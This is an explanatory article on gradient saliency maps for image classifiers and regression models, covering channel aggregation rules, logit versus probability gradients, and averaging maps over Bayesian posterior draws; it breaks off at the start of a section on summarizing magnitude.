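# Gradient Saliency Maps for Image Models, and the Effect of Averaging over Predictive Uncertainty

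## Image models, derivatives and predictive uncertainty

A gradient saliency map is a picture, the same size as a model's input image, in which each pixel's value measures how strongly the model's output would respond to a small change in that pixel of the input. Researchers draw these maps because modern image models are hard to interpret in any other way. A neural network that names the object in a photograph, or predicts poverty from a satellite picture, can contain millions of adjustable numbers (its weights), and a reader can learn almost nothing from their values about why one picture got a particular answer. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists several other names for these pictures, including sensitivity map and pixel attribution map, and some authors write "salience" instead of "saliency".

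In vision research, "saliency map" has a separate meaning: a map of the places in a scene that people look at first. Researchers build these maps by showing pictures to volunteers and recording their gaze with an eye tracker. A gradient saliency map is computed from the model without human viewers, so it can have a large value on a strip of grass that nobody looks at if the model's output depends on the grass.

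### Images as arrays, models as functions

A digital image is an array of numbers with a width, a height and a number of channels, also called bands. An ordinary colour photograph has red, green and blue channels. Satellites often record light that people cannot see. *Image-based Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (Jerzak, Johansson and Daoud, 2022) studies a cash-grant experiment in Uganda using Landsat satellite images with green, near-infrared and short-wave infrared bands. The same researchers used these bands to study aid programmes in Nigeria, at a resolution of 14.25 metres per pixel. At that resolution, a three-band image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels covers about 14.6 kilometres on each side and contains just over 3.1 million numbers.

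A predictive model is a function that takes such an array and returns a number. For a classifier the number is usually the probability of a class. The classifier first computes a raw score for each class, the logit, and then turns the logits $S_1, S_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}.$$

A regression model instead returns a quantity, such as the average wealth of a village. It can also return a predicted treatment effect, such as the difference between a person's expected outcome with a grant and without one, given a picture of the area where the person lives.

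### Derivatives, and how software computes them

Take an image of one pixel with two channels, green brightness $g$ and near-infrared brightness $n$, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a model computes the probability $p$ that the pixel shows cropland as follows:

$$z = 4n - 2g - 1, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

At $g = n = 0.5$, the score $z$ is 0 and $p$ is 0.5. The partial derivative of $p$ with respect to $n$ is the rate at which $p$ changes when $n$ changes slightly and $g$ is held fixed. Here it equals 1, so raising $n$ from 0.50 to 0.51 raises $p$ from 0.50 to about 0.51. The partial derivative with respect to $g$ is −0.5, so the same increase in $g$ lowers $p$ by about 0.005. The sign of a derivative shows whether $p$ rises or falls as the input increases, and its size shows how steeply. Since each channel has its own derivative, a map must reduce several values to one per pixel, for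 instance by adding them, which preserves a sign, or by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which discards it.

One way to get these rates is to nudge each input in turn, run the model again and divide the change in output by the size of the nudge. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, explain that this is inaccurate and slow. A large nudge gives a poor approximation to the derivative, while a tiny one produces a change in output that is obscured by rounding errors. The number of model runs also grows with the number of inputs. The satellite square above would need more than three million runs for a single map.

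Backpropagation, the algorithm that trains neural networks, needs one forward pass and one backward pass. The forward pass runs the model and stores the intermediate values. The backward pass starts at the output and works towards the image by the chain rule. For any intermediate value $v$, it adds up contributions from every later value $w$ that depends directly on $v$:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial v} = \sum_{w} \frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\,\frac{\partial w}{\partial v}.$$

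In the cropland example, the backward pass first computes the derivative of $p$ with respect to $z$, which is $p(1-p) = 0.25$. It then multiplies 0.25 by 4 to get the derivative for $n$, and by −2 to get the derivative for $g$. The software computes the shared factor 0.25 only once. In a deep network, almost all of the computation is shared across pixels in this way. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) calls the general result the "cheap gradient principle": computing a full gradient takes at most a fixed multiple of the computation needed to run the function, however many inputs there are.

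Training uses the derivatives of an error with respect to the weights to change the weights. A saliency map uses the derivatives with respect to the image, without changing the weights. Baydin and colleagues point out that the same backward pass can also supply these derivatives.

### From regression coefficients to saliency maps

In a linear regression without interactions, a variable's coefficient is the derivative of the predicted outcome with respect to that variable. The Nigeria paper, *Integrating Earth Observation Data into Causal Inference* (Jerzak, Johansson and Daoud, 2023), uses this fact to introduce saliency maps to social scientists. If the coefficient on years of schooling is 3, the predicted outcome is 3 units higher with one more year of schooling, all else equal, for every person in the data. In the cropland model, which is a logistic regression, the coefficients 4 and −2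 are the derivatives of the score $z$ everywhere, but the derivatives of the probability depend on $n$ and $g$. At $n = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, they are 0.42 and −0.21. In a deep network, even the derivatives of the score change from image to image.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, built the first widely used saliency maps for image networks on exactly this comparison. If a class score were a linear function of the image, $S_c(I) = w^\top I + b$, the sizes of the entries of $w$ would rank the pixels by importance. A network's score is far from linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it well:

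$$S_c(I) \approx S_c(I_0) + w^\top (I - I_0), \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

The map consists of the entries of $w$ arranged as an image. For colour images, the three researchers kept the largest absolute derivative among the channels at each pixel. They differentiated the logit of a class rather than its probability. They note in a related experiment that a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall.

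Their network had learned 1,000 classes from 1.2 million labelled photographs, with no information about where the objects were. To test whether the maps could still locate objects, they marked the pixels with the top 5% of saliency values as likely object and those in the bottom 30% as likely background, then gave both sets to an algorithm that separates regions by colour. In a 2013 localisation contest, this procedure had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had used location data in training. So the maps carry information about where objects are. The result is weaker evidence that the maps explain the network's answer, because the colour algorithm filled in much of each object and because a network can base its answer on the background.

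The idea is older than image networks. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed explaining a single prediction by the gradient of the predicted class probability. Their test cases included flower measurements, handwritten digits and drug molecules. Simonyan and colleagues credit this earlier work.

Not every model has useful derivatives. The Nigeria paper lists generalized linear models (the family that includes linear and logistic regression), convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers as differentiable, and tree-based models and models that involve discrete optimisation as non-differentiable. A decision tree sorts inputs into groups by yes-or-no thresholds and gives every input in the same final group the same prediction. The derivative of its output is therefore zero within each group and undefined where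 the prediction jumps between groups. Averaging many trees makes the jumps smaller, but the derivative is still zero or undefined.

Jerzak and colleagues ask for a continuously differentiable model, but many convolutional networks contain units that output the larger of zero and their input, and these units are not differentiable at zero. By convention, software lets the derivative through in the backward pass where the unit's input was positive and sets it to zero elsewhere. An image almost never makes a unit's input exactly zero, so the convention causes little trouble for computing a map.

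For models without derivatives, Baehrens and colleagues suggest fitting a smooth model that imitates the original and differentiating the imitation. They tried this on a classifier that labels an iris flower by a vote among the four most similar flowers in the training data. When the classifier had to tell *Iris versicolor* from two other species, the derivatives pointed in opposite directions for those two species, because one has smaller petals than *versicolor* and the other has larger ones. A single coefficient for petal size could not have shown this difference. The derivatives describe the imitation, not the original model, and depend on how smooth the imitation is. In another of their examples, an overly smooth imitation produced derivatives that pointed the wrong way for part of one class.

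### When the prediction is random

Ordinary training ends with a single value for each weight, and the network then gives the same output every time it receives the same image. Other models treat the weights as uncertain. Jospin, Laga and colleagues (2020), in *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks*, describe how this works. The modeller starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights $\theta$ before any data arrive, and updates it with the training data $D$ by Bayes' theorem:

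$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta).$$

The result, called the posterior, gives high probability to weights that fit the data and were plausible beforehand. When data are scarce, many sets of weights fit about equally well, and they can give different predictions for a new image.

One set of weights sampled from the posterior is a draw, and each draw $\theta_i$ gives its own prediction $f_{\theta_i}(m)$ for an image $m$. The model's overall prediction is the average over the whole posterior. Nobody can compute that average exactly for a network of realistic size, so practitioners take $N$ draws and use their mean:

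$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \mid D}\,[f_\theta(m)] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_{\theta_i}(m).$$

This is a Monte Carlo average. If five draws give cropland probabilities of 0.62, 0.70, 0.55, 0.66 and 0.67, the average is 0.64 and the standard deviation is about 0.06. If the draws are independent, the typical error of the average is inversely proportional to the square root of their number, so four times as many draws halve it. Jospin and colleagues treat agreement between draws as a sign of low uncertainty and disagreement as a sign of high uncertainty. They distinguish uncertainty that comes from a lack of data, which the posterior captures, from noise in the process that generates the data. More data would reduce the first but not the noise.

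Sampling from the posterior of a large network is hard, and most methods only approximate it. One of the simplest uses dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step. If dropout stays on at prediction time, each run uses a slightly different network. *Specifying Weight Priors in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks with Empirical Bayes* (2019) lists this method, Monte Carlo dropout, as a way to approximate the posterior and credits it to Gal and Ghahramani (2016). Another option is a deep ensemble, which trains several copies of a network from different random starts and treats each copy as a draw from the posterior.

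Randomness can also be part of a model's design. The model in the Uganda paper randomly assigns each image to a group of places with similar treatment effects, with probabilities that depend on the image. Those probabilities come from a network with uncertain weights, so they also vary with each draw of the weights. Jerzak and colleagues average the probabilities and then differentiate the average, which gives one map for the averaged prediction.

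### Explaining the model and learning about the world

People use these maps for two purposes that are easy to confuse. One is to explain the model by finding which pixels its output depends on. The other is to use the model to learn something about the world. For example, an applicant rejected by a bank's software wants to know what the software responded to, even if it makes poor decisions. A biologist who trains a model on gene data is interested in the model only as a way to learn about genes.

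*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) draws this distinction for Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a prediction among its inputs. The paper compares two ways of computing the values on one example from credit risk and one from biology, finds that a different way works better in each, and concludes that the choice depends on the application. According to *ExplainerPFN* (2026), an explanation that is true to the model can involve combinations of inputs that never occur in practice, while one that is true to the data is affected by any errors in the estimate of how the inputs vary together. A derivative is true to the model, because it describes a change to one pixel with all its neighbours held fixed, whether or not the resulting image could occur in practice.

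*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, warns that gradient-based methods measure associations and support causal conclusions only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. This warning seems right for conclusions about the world, but it is too strict for conclusions about the model, at least for a plain derivative, because anyone can change the pixel, run the model again and see how the output changes. The derivative does not show whether changing the thing in the picture, such as building the road that the pixel shows, would change anything for the people who live there.

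Baehrens and colleagues pursued both aims with one model, which predicted whether a chemical causes mutations. Its derivatives showed that a chemical group called an epoxide generally raised the predicted risk, except in steroids, where the derivative was close to zero. Toxicologists had known since the 1980s that epoxides do not have this effect in steroids, so the map correctly described both the model and the chemistry. The derivatives also hinted at a similar but weaker exception for a second group, the aliphatic nitrosamines, which the researchers had not seen discussed in the pharmaceutical literature. Only laboratory work could settle whether that exception is real. The researchers also warn that a gradient explains a model that "may or may not capture the true situation", and they use outliers as an example. A single outlier can distort the model's predictions nearby, and it distorts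 the derivatives even more. The map near an outlier still describes the model correctly, but it can be wrong about which features matter in reality.

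## The directional map and the magnitude map

In the Uganda paper, Jerzak and colleagues merge the derivatives of a pixel's channels into one number in two different ways. Both maps show how the probability of a given group of places, or cluster, depends on each pixel. The directional map adds the derivatives:

$$s^{\text{Direction}}_{whk} = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}\left[\Pr(Z_i = k \mid M_i = m)\right]}{\partial m_{whc}}.$$

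The magnitude map squares them, adds the squares and takes the square root:

$$s^{\text{Magnitude}}_{whk} = \sqrt{\sum_{c=1}^{C} \left(\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}\left[\Pr(Z_i = k \mid M_i = m)\right]}{\partial m_{whc}}\right)^2}.$$

Here $w$ and $h$ are the pixel's horizontal and vertical positions, $c$ indexes the $C$ channels, and $m_{whc}$ is the pixel's value in channel $c$. $M_i$ stands for the image of place $i$, and $m$ is the particular image being examined. $Z_i$ is the cluster that place $i$ belongs to, and $k$ is the cluster for which the map is computed. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages the probability over the model's random draws. Both formulas also apply to models without clusters. In a classifier, $k$ can be any class, and in a regression model, the predicted quantity replaces the probability.

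Suppose the derivatives at pixel A are 0.4, −0.3 and 0.1. Its directional value is 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.2, and its magnitude is √(0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01) ≈ 0.51. At pixel B, the derivatives are 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, so the directional value is 0 and the magnitude is √0.14 ≈ 0.37. On a directional map, pixel B looks the same as a pixel that has no effect on the output, although the output responds to it nearly three-quarters as strongly as to pixel A.

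The difference is easiest to see geometrically. Write $g$ for the list of derivatives at one pixel and $v$ for a small change to that pixel's channels. The output then changes by about

$$g \cdot v = \lVert g \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two. The directional value is $g \cdot (1, \dots, 1)$, the rate at which the output changes when all channels rise together, each by the same amount. In a colour photograph this roughly means making the pixel brighter without changing its colour much. The magnitude is $\lVert g \rVert$, the largest rate that any change of unit length can produce, and the change that produces it points along $g$ itself. For pixel A, this best direction is about (0.78, −0.59, 0.20), so the quickest way to raise the output is to raise the first channel, lower the second and leave the third nearly alone. A step of length 0.01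 that way raises the output by about 0.005. Raising all three channels by 0.01 is a longer step, but it raises the output by only 0.002.

The two maps are on different scales. Three derivatives of 0.2 give a directional value of 0.6 and a magnitude of 0.35. The absolute directional value can be up to $\sqrt{C}$ times the magnitude, and it reaches that limit only when all the derivatives are equal.

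Cancellation can make a whole map zero. If the cropland model of the previous section instead had the score $z = 4n - 4g - 1$, where $g$ is again green brightness, it would depend only on the difference between near-infrared and green. Its directional value would then be zero for every image, however strongly the prediction depended on the pixel. A vegetation model could easily come close to this, because plants stand out by the contrast between near-infrared and visible light.

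For some images, though, the sum is the right rule. People often feed a grey image, such as an X-ray, to a network built for colour by copying each grey value into all three channels. Changing a pixel's grey value then changes all three channels equally, so by the chain rule the directional value is the derivative with respect to that grey value.

### The scale of each channel

A derivative is a change in output per unit of input, so it depends on the unit. Many practitioners standardize the bands before training: they subtract a band's mean $\mu_c$ and divide by its standard deviation $\sigma_c$. With $x_c = (m_c - \mu_c)/\sigma_c$, the chain rule gives

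$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_c} = \sigma_c \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial m_c}.$$

Subtracting each band's mean leaves the derivatives unchanged, but dividing by its standard deviation multiplies the band's derivatives by that standard deviation. Suppose the three bands have standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. Pixel A's derivatives become 0.04, −0.06 and 0.01, and its directional value changes from 0.2 to −0.01, even though the model, the image and the prediction are the same. Pixel B's directional value changes from 0 to −0.02, so the pixel is no longer blank. The magnitude cannot change sign, but the bands' relative contributions to it can change. At pixel A, the first band contributes most before standardizing, and the second contributes most afterwards.

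Both raw and standardized units are valid. In raw units, the directional map describes an equal step in every band. In standardized units, it describes a step of one standard deviation in every band, which seems the fairer comparison when some bands vary much more than others. Scaling all bands by the same factor does not change the pattern on either map. For example, recoding them from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1 multiplies every value on both maps by 255. But a reader who does not know how the bands were scaled cannot interpret the sign of a directional map, or compare two pixels on either map with much confidence.

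### Reading the sign

A positive directional value means that raising the pixel's channels together raises the probability of class $k$, and a negative value means that it lowers it. With two classes, the choice of $k$ hardly matters. The two probabilities add up to 1, so whatever one gains the other loses:

$$\frac{\partial P_2}{\partial m_{whc}} = -\frac{\partial P_1}{\partial m_{whc}}.$$

The directional maps of the two classes are therefore exact negatives of each other, and the magnitude maps, which square the derivatives, are identical, so one map of each kind is enough. This applies to the Uganda analysis, which has two clusters. With three or more classes, the directional maps add up to zero at each pixel, but no single map determines another.

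Whether the sign is informative about a scene depends on what raising the channels would mean there. In a single-band astronomical image, a higher pixel value means more light. *AutoSourceID-FeatureExtractor* (Stoppa, Ruiz de Austri and colleagues, 2023) describes a network trained to estimate a star's brightness and the exact position of its centre from such an image, 32 by 32 pixels in size. With one band there are no channels to merge, so the directional value is the derivative and the magnitude is its absolute value. The saliency maps for the horizontal and vertical position each had a dipole-like structure, with two lobes. The researchers tentatively suggest that the network had learned the direction in which the star's position changes, and they call for further study.

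Simple arithmetic gives a reason to expect two lobes. The most basic estimate of a star's horizontal position is the average of the pixel positions $x_j$, weighted by their brightness $I_j$:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{\sum_j x_j I_j}{\sum_j I_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial \hat{x}}{\partial I_j} = \frac{x_j - \hat{x}}{\sum_j I_j}.$$

The derivative is positive to the right of the centre and negative to the left, because extra light on the right moves the estimate to the right. A good estimator would also give little weight to pixels far from the star, which contain only background noise, and the network's maps were weak near the edges. The opposite signs are a fairly safe inference from the arithmetic, but the published maps don't confirm them, because the colour scale runs from less important to more important and an unsigned map would also have two lobes.

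When an image has more than one channel, the sign of the gradient can be easy to interpret in each channel but not in the sum over channels. Spagnolo, Molchanova and colleagues (2024), in *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation*, studied a network that outlines brain lesions using two kinds of MRI scan: FLAIR, where lesions are brighter than healthy tissue, and MPRAGE, where they are darker. Matching this difference in brightness, the gradients inside a lesion were mostly positive for FLAIR and mostly negative for MPRAGE, and just outside it the signs were reversed. After the researchers standardized the intensities and excluded gradients smaller than 0.1 in size, the median of the positive FLAIR gradients for correctly detected lesions was 0.50, and the median of the negative MPRAGE gradients was −0.20. They kept a separate map for each kind of scan.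 If the two were summed into one directional map, a point with both median values would show 0.30, as if the MPRAGE scan counted against the lesion, although both scans support it. A magnitude map would show 0.54 at that point.

In ordinary photographs, the sign of the gradient depends on the setting. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) illustrate this with a ball in *SmoothGrad*, which introduced averaging saliency maps over noisy copies of an image. A white ball on a dark background would have a positive gradient, because brightening the ball makes it stand out more, while a dark ball on a bright background would have a negative one. Both gradients show that the network uses the ball. The researchers found that positive gradients indicate evidence for the class when handwritten digits are always white on black, but that absolute values give clearer maps for varied photographs.

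Satellite bands are even harder to interpret. The bands in the Uganda images capture information about vegetation, water content and heat, among other things. Denser, wetter vegetation typically reflects more near-infrared light and less short-wave infrared, so it is hard to name a change on the ground that would raise all three bands equally. Jerzak and colleagues therefore propose the magnitude map, which avoids having to interpret intensity in different bands but does not show whether a change would raise or lower the probability. An analyst who knows how the bands differ between, say, bare soil and crops can keep the sign by taking that difference as $v$ and mapping $g \cdot v$. Its sign shows whether a small step from soil towards crops would raise the prediction. The directional map is the special case in which $v$ is 1 in every band.

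Researchers disagree about what to do with negative gradients. *Guided AbsoluteGrad* (Huang and Liu, 2024) sorts earlier work into three camps: those that discard negative gradients as belonging to other classes, those that hold that their meaning depends on the data, and those that treat them as evidence about the class. Huang and Liu side with the last camp and build their method on absolute values. It beat seven other gradient-based methods on photographs of objects, skin lesions and places, partly on a measure of their own that rewards maps for concentrating on the object. Much of this dispute does not arise for a plain derivative, because a negative value means that lowering the pixel would raise the output, so discarding it removes a real effect of the pixel on the model. Researchers can still disagree about whether the size of a gradient is a good guide to where the object is, which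 depends on the picture as much as on the model.

### Other ways to merge channels

The directional and magnitude maps use two of several rules for combining a pixel's channel derivatives. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute derivative at each pixel. Others add the absolute values, or multiply each derivative by the input value before adding. The table applies each rule to pixels A and B in their original units, with all three channels at 0.5.

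| Rule | Pixel A | Pixel B | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (directional) | 0.2 | 0 | Rate of change when all channels rise together |
| Root of summed squares (magnitude) | 0.51 | 0.37 | Largest rate for any change of unit length |
| Largest absolute value | 0.4 | 0.3 | Largest rate when only one channel changes |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.8 | 0.6 | Largest rate when each channel can go up or down by one unit |
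| Gradient times input | 0.1 | 0 | The pixel's contribution to the output, if the model is linear |

The three unsigned rules differ only in which changes they allow, and their results are never far apart. With three channels, the magnitude is between 1 and 1.73 times the largest absolute value, and the sum of absolute values is between 1 and 1.73 times the magnitude. Unsigned maps of the same image therefore usually look alike, and the choice between a signed and an unsigned rule matters far more. *There and Back Again* (2020) compares the sum, the largest absolute value and the root of summed squares for the channels of a network's internal layers, and likens the sum to a vote. The comparison also fits the directional map, where channels with opposite signs can offset each other.

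Evidence on which rule works best is mixed. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient methods consistently relied on absolute values to perform well, and used absolute values for them in its later experiments. But *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (2020) found that when a method removes the signs before merging channels, the map can highlight prominent objects unrelated to the output it is supposed to explain. The magnitude map also removes the signs before adding. The effect may be weaker for input pixels, because the finding is for internal layers, which have many more channels than the three bands of a satellite image. Still, a sharp outline of an object on a magnitude map is not by itself evidence that the object drove the prediction.

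Unlike the gradient alone, gradient times input gives the contribution of each input to the output of a linear model. If $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$, input $i$ adds $w_i x_i$ to the total, and Smilkov and colleagues accept the rule for that purpose. They also point out its main defect, which is that a pixel with the value 0 can never appear on the map. If 0 stands for black, the map will not highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the network recognised the ball perfectly.

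The rule also depends on where the scale starts. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two networks that computed the same function of handwritten digits, one using pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other using values from −1 to 0. Their plain gradients were identical, but gradient times input gave different maps. The same shift would change pixel A's value in the table from 0.1 to −0.1. Shifting the scale doesn't change plain gradients, but stretching it does, as shown above.

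### Logits or probabilities

Jerzak and colleagues differentiate a probability, whereas Simonyan and colleagues differentiated a logit. With two classes, the relation between the two is short enough to derive in full. Write $d = S_1 - S_2$ for the difference between the logits. Then

$$p = \frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1} + e^{S_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dd} = \frac{e^{-d}}{(1 + e^{-d})^2} = p(1-p),$$

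and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\nabla d = p(1-p)\,(\nabla S_1 - \nabla S_2).$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the model is undecided, 0.09 at $p = 0.9$ and about 0.001 at $p = 0.999$. A pixel with the same effect on the logits is therefore about 250 times fainter on the probability map at $p = 0.999$ than when the model is undecided. For a single draw of the model, the factor is the same at every pixel of an image, so it does not change the pattern, and rescaling each map to its own maximum removes it. Without rescaling, it affects comparisons of brightness between images. A nearly blank map can mean that no pixel matters, or that the model is so confident that no small change would move the probability.

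Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out the relation for any number of classes. In the notation used here, for any input $x$,

$$\frac{\partial P_k}{\partial x} = P_k \left( \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x} - \sum_j P_j \frac{\partial S_j}{\partial x} \right).$$

The bracket is the difference between the effect of $x$ on the logit of class $k$ and its probability-weighted average effect on all the logits. If a pixel raises every logit by the same amount, the prediction does not change, so the bracket is zero. A logit map can still highlight that pixel strongly.

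The formula also shows that a probability map is a contrast between classes. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated experiments by Wang and Wang (2022) on this point. They changed images along different gradients, by at most 0.003 per pixel value, in nine trained networks. Following the contrast between classes raised the accuracy and the probability of the target class, while following the logit gradient raised the logit. The three reviewers remark that this result is nearly guaranteed, since the gradient of the probability is bound to be good at changing the probability.

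Their test on photographs of birds shows more about when the choice matters. It used Grad-CAM, which computes a coarser map from gradients at an internal layer. For images with two plausible species, the logit maps for the two species looked much alike, while the probability maps were almost complementary. When the reviewers kept only the regions that favoured the second-ranked species and blurred the rest, its probability relative to the top-ranked species rose from 0.29 to 0.76 with the probability map, but only to 0.46 with the logit map. For images with one dominant species, keeping the favourable regions gave almost identical results with either map.

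Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raise a more basic objection to logit maps. Take any function $g(x)$ of the image and add it to every logit, so that $\tilde{S}_k = S_k + g$. The probabilities stay the same, because the common factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{S_k + g}}{\sum_j e^{S_j + g}} = \frac{e^{g} e^{S_k}}{e^{g} \sum_j e^{S_j}} = P_k.$$

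The logit gradients, however, become $\nabla S_k + \nabla g$. Since $g$ is arbitrary, someone could choose it to put an unrelated drawing in every image's logit map without changing any prediction. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logit gradients are "meaningless on their own", and they advise practitioners to avoid tools based on them. The objection does not apply to gradients of probabilities or of the difference between two logits, because $g$ cancels out in both.

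Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logit maps of ordinary networks often look sensible because the logits also form a rough model of what images of each class look like, and the logit gradients reflect this hidden model. To test this, they trained networks on small photographs in 100 classes. One network had an added penalty that brought the hidden model closer to the real images, and another had a penalty that drove it away. They then replaced the pixels that each network's gradients ranked as least important and measured the loss of accuracy. The gradients of the improved network identified unimportant pixels better than those of an ordinary network, even when used to explain the ordinary network. The gradients of the network with the degraded hidden model did worst. This supports the suggestion but doesn't prove it. It is also relevant to the backdoor benchmark, in which the gradient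 methods' results varied between logits and probabilities, but logits were better at locating the relevant region. If logit gradients partly reflect what a class looks like, they could locate the object well and still be a poor guide to why the network chose that class over another.

Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, but make an exception for methods that work poorly when gradients vanish. For plain gradients, differentiating the log-odds, $\log\frac{P_k}{1-P_k}$, avoids both problems. The resulting gradient, $\frac{\nabla P_k}{P_k(1-P_k)}$, does not vanish merely because the model is confident, and it does not change when the same function is added to every logit. With two classes, it is $\nabla S_1 - \nabla S_2$.

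The observable predictions do not fully determine the gradient, whichever output is chosen. Srinivas and Fleuret also consider adding a small, high-frequency term, $\epsilon \sin(mx)$, to the training loss, which is a function of the probabilities. This term changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$ but can change its derivative by as much as $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its derivative can change by as much as 10.

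## What averaging does to a gradient map, mathematically

Both formulas in the Uganda paper have the expectation inside the derivative, so Jerzak and colleagues average first and then differentiate. An analyst could instead compute one map per draw and then average the maps. The two orders almost always agree for the directional map but can give very different results for the magnitude map.

### Exchanging the average and the derivative

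With a finite number of draws, the exchange is a rule from school calculus: the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. If $x$ is the value of one channel at one pixel of the image $m$, then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_{\theta_i}(m)\right] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f_{\theta_i}(m)}{\partial x}.$$

The full posterior usually covers infinitely many sets of weights, so the expectation is an integral, and more care is needed. Write $m + h e_x$ for the image with $h$ added to $x$. By the definition of a derivative,

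$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\,\mathbb{E}[f_\theta(m)] = \lim_{h\to 0}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f_\theta(m + h e_x) - f_\theta(m)}{h}\right].$$

Moving the limit inside the expectation turns the right-hand side into the average of the draws' derivatives. The dominated convergence theorem allows this move under two conditions. Almost every draw must have a derivative at $m$, and for small $h$ the fraction must stay within a bound $L_\theta$ that does not depend on $h$ and has a finite average over the draws. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019), a survey of ways to differentiate averages, gives the simpler practical rule that the move works for differentiable functions and can fail for functions that jump.

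Ordinary image networks have kinks, because many of their units output the larger of zero and their input. Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, show that the kinks do no harm. They begin with a lemma about any explanation method $\mathcal{T}$ that is linear in the prediction function and has no separate dependence on the weights. For such a method, explaining the average gives the same map as averaging the explanations:

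$$\mathcal{T}\big[\mathbb{E}_\theta f_\theta\big](m) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathcal{T}[f_\theta](m)\big].$$

Differentiation is linear wherever the derivatives exist, so the proof only has to deal with kinks, the points where they don't. For any fixed set of weights, the images that lie exactly on a kink have zero volume, just as a line has zero area. Adding up over images first, and then over weights, therefore gives a total probability of zero for all pairs of an image and a set of weights that lie on a kink. Adding up in the other order must give the same total, so for almost every image, the weights that put a kink there have probability zero. The equation thus holds for all images except a set of zero volume. The theorem covers plain gradients, gradient times input, and integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a reference image to the actual one.

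Bykov and colleagues do not discuss the bound $L_\theta$ in their proof, but common models satisfy it. In a network made of weight layers and the units just described, the output can change no faster than the product of the layers' largest stretching factors. If the weights are normally distributed, that product has a finite average.

The exchange saves memory. To differentiate the averaged prediction directly, the software must keep the weights and intermediate values of all $n$ draws until the backward pass, which Bykov and colleagues call "computationally exhausting". With the exchange, it can process one draw at a time, adding the derivatives to a running total and discarding everything else. For the three-band satellite square described earlier, which has 3.1 million numbers, the running total takes up about 13 megabytes at four bytes per number, regardless of the number of draws. The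 exchange saves little time, since both methods need $n$ forward and $n$ backward passes.

The running total must keep the channels separate and the signs intact so that an analyst can form both maps at the end. Summing over channels at each draw would give the same directional map, because the order of summation does not matter, but squaring before totaling the draws changes the magnitude map.

### Where the exchange fails

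Suppose each draw outputs 1 if a pixel's brightness $x$ exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The averaged output is $x$, which has slope 1. Each draw is flat except at its own threshold, so the average of the slopes is 0. Averaging the draws' gradient maps would therefore give a blank map, even though the averaged prediction depends on the pixel. Decision trees with random thresholds behave this way.

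*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022) analyses a similar example from robotics and shows that the estimated variance of the slopes is also zero, because every sampled slope is zero. An analyst who checks the spread of the draws would mistake the blank map for a very precise estimate.

The Uganda model assigns each image to a cluster at random, which could cause this kind of problem. If an analyst sampled assignments and coded each as 1 or 0, their average would approach the cluster probability, but the derivative of every sampled assignment would be zero. The published formulas avoid this by using the probability $\Pr(Z_i = k \mid M_i = m)$ itself, which the network computes as a continuous function of the image, so only the weights need to be sampled.

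A very steep slope also causes trouble, even though the exchange is valid for it. *Adaptive Horizon Actor-Critic for Policy Learning in Contact-Rich Differentiable Simulation* (2024) replaces the jump with a ramp from −1 to 1 of width $\nu$ and adds normally distributed noise to the input. The average of the slopes is now correct in theory, but small samples produce what the paper calls "empirical bias". For example, with a ramp of width 0.01, centred noise and a noise standard deviation of 1, only about 0.4% of draws land on the ramp, where the slope is 200. The true slope of the average is about 0.8. With 100 draws, there is a 67% chance that none lands on the ramp and the estimate is 0. Otherwise the estimate is at least 2. Trained image networks are rarely this extreme, but one with a sharp boundary between two classes can have the same problem to a lesser degree.

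### Three ways to summarize magnitude

For one pixel, let $g_\theta$ be the list of the $C$ channel derivatives in draw $\theta$, and let $\bar g = \mathbb{E}[g_\theta]$ be their average. Since the magnitude involves squares and a root, an analyst can average at three different stages:

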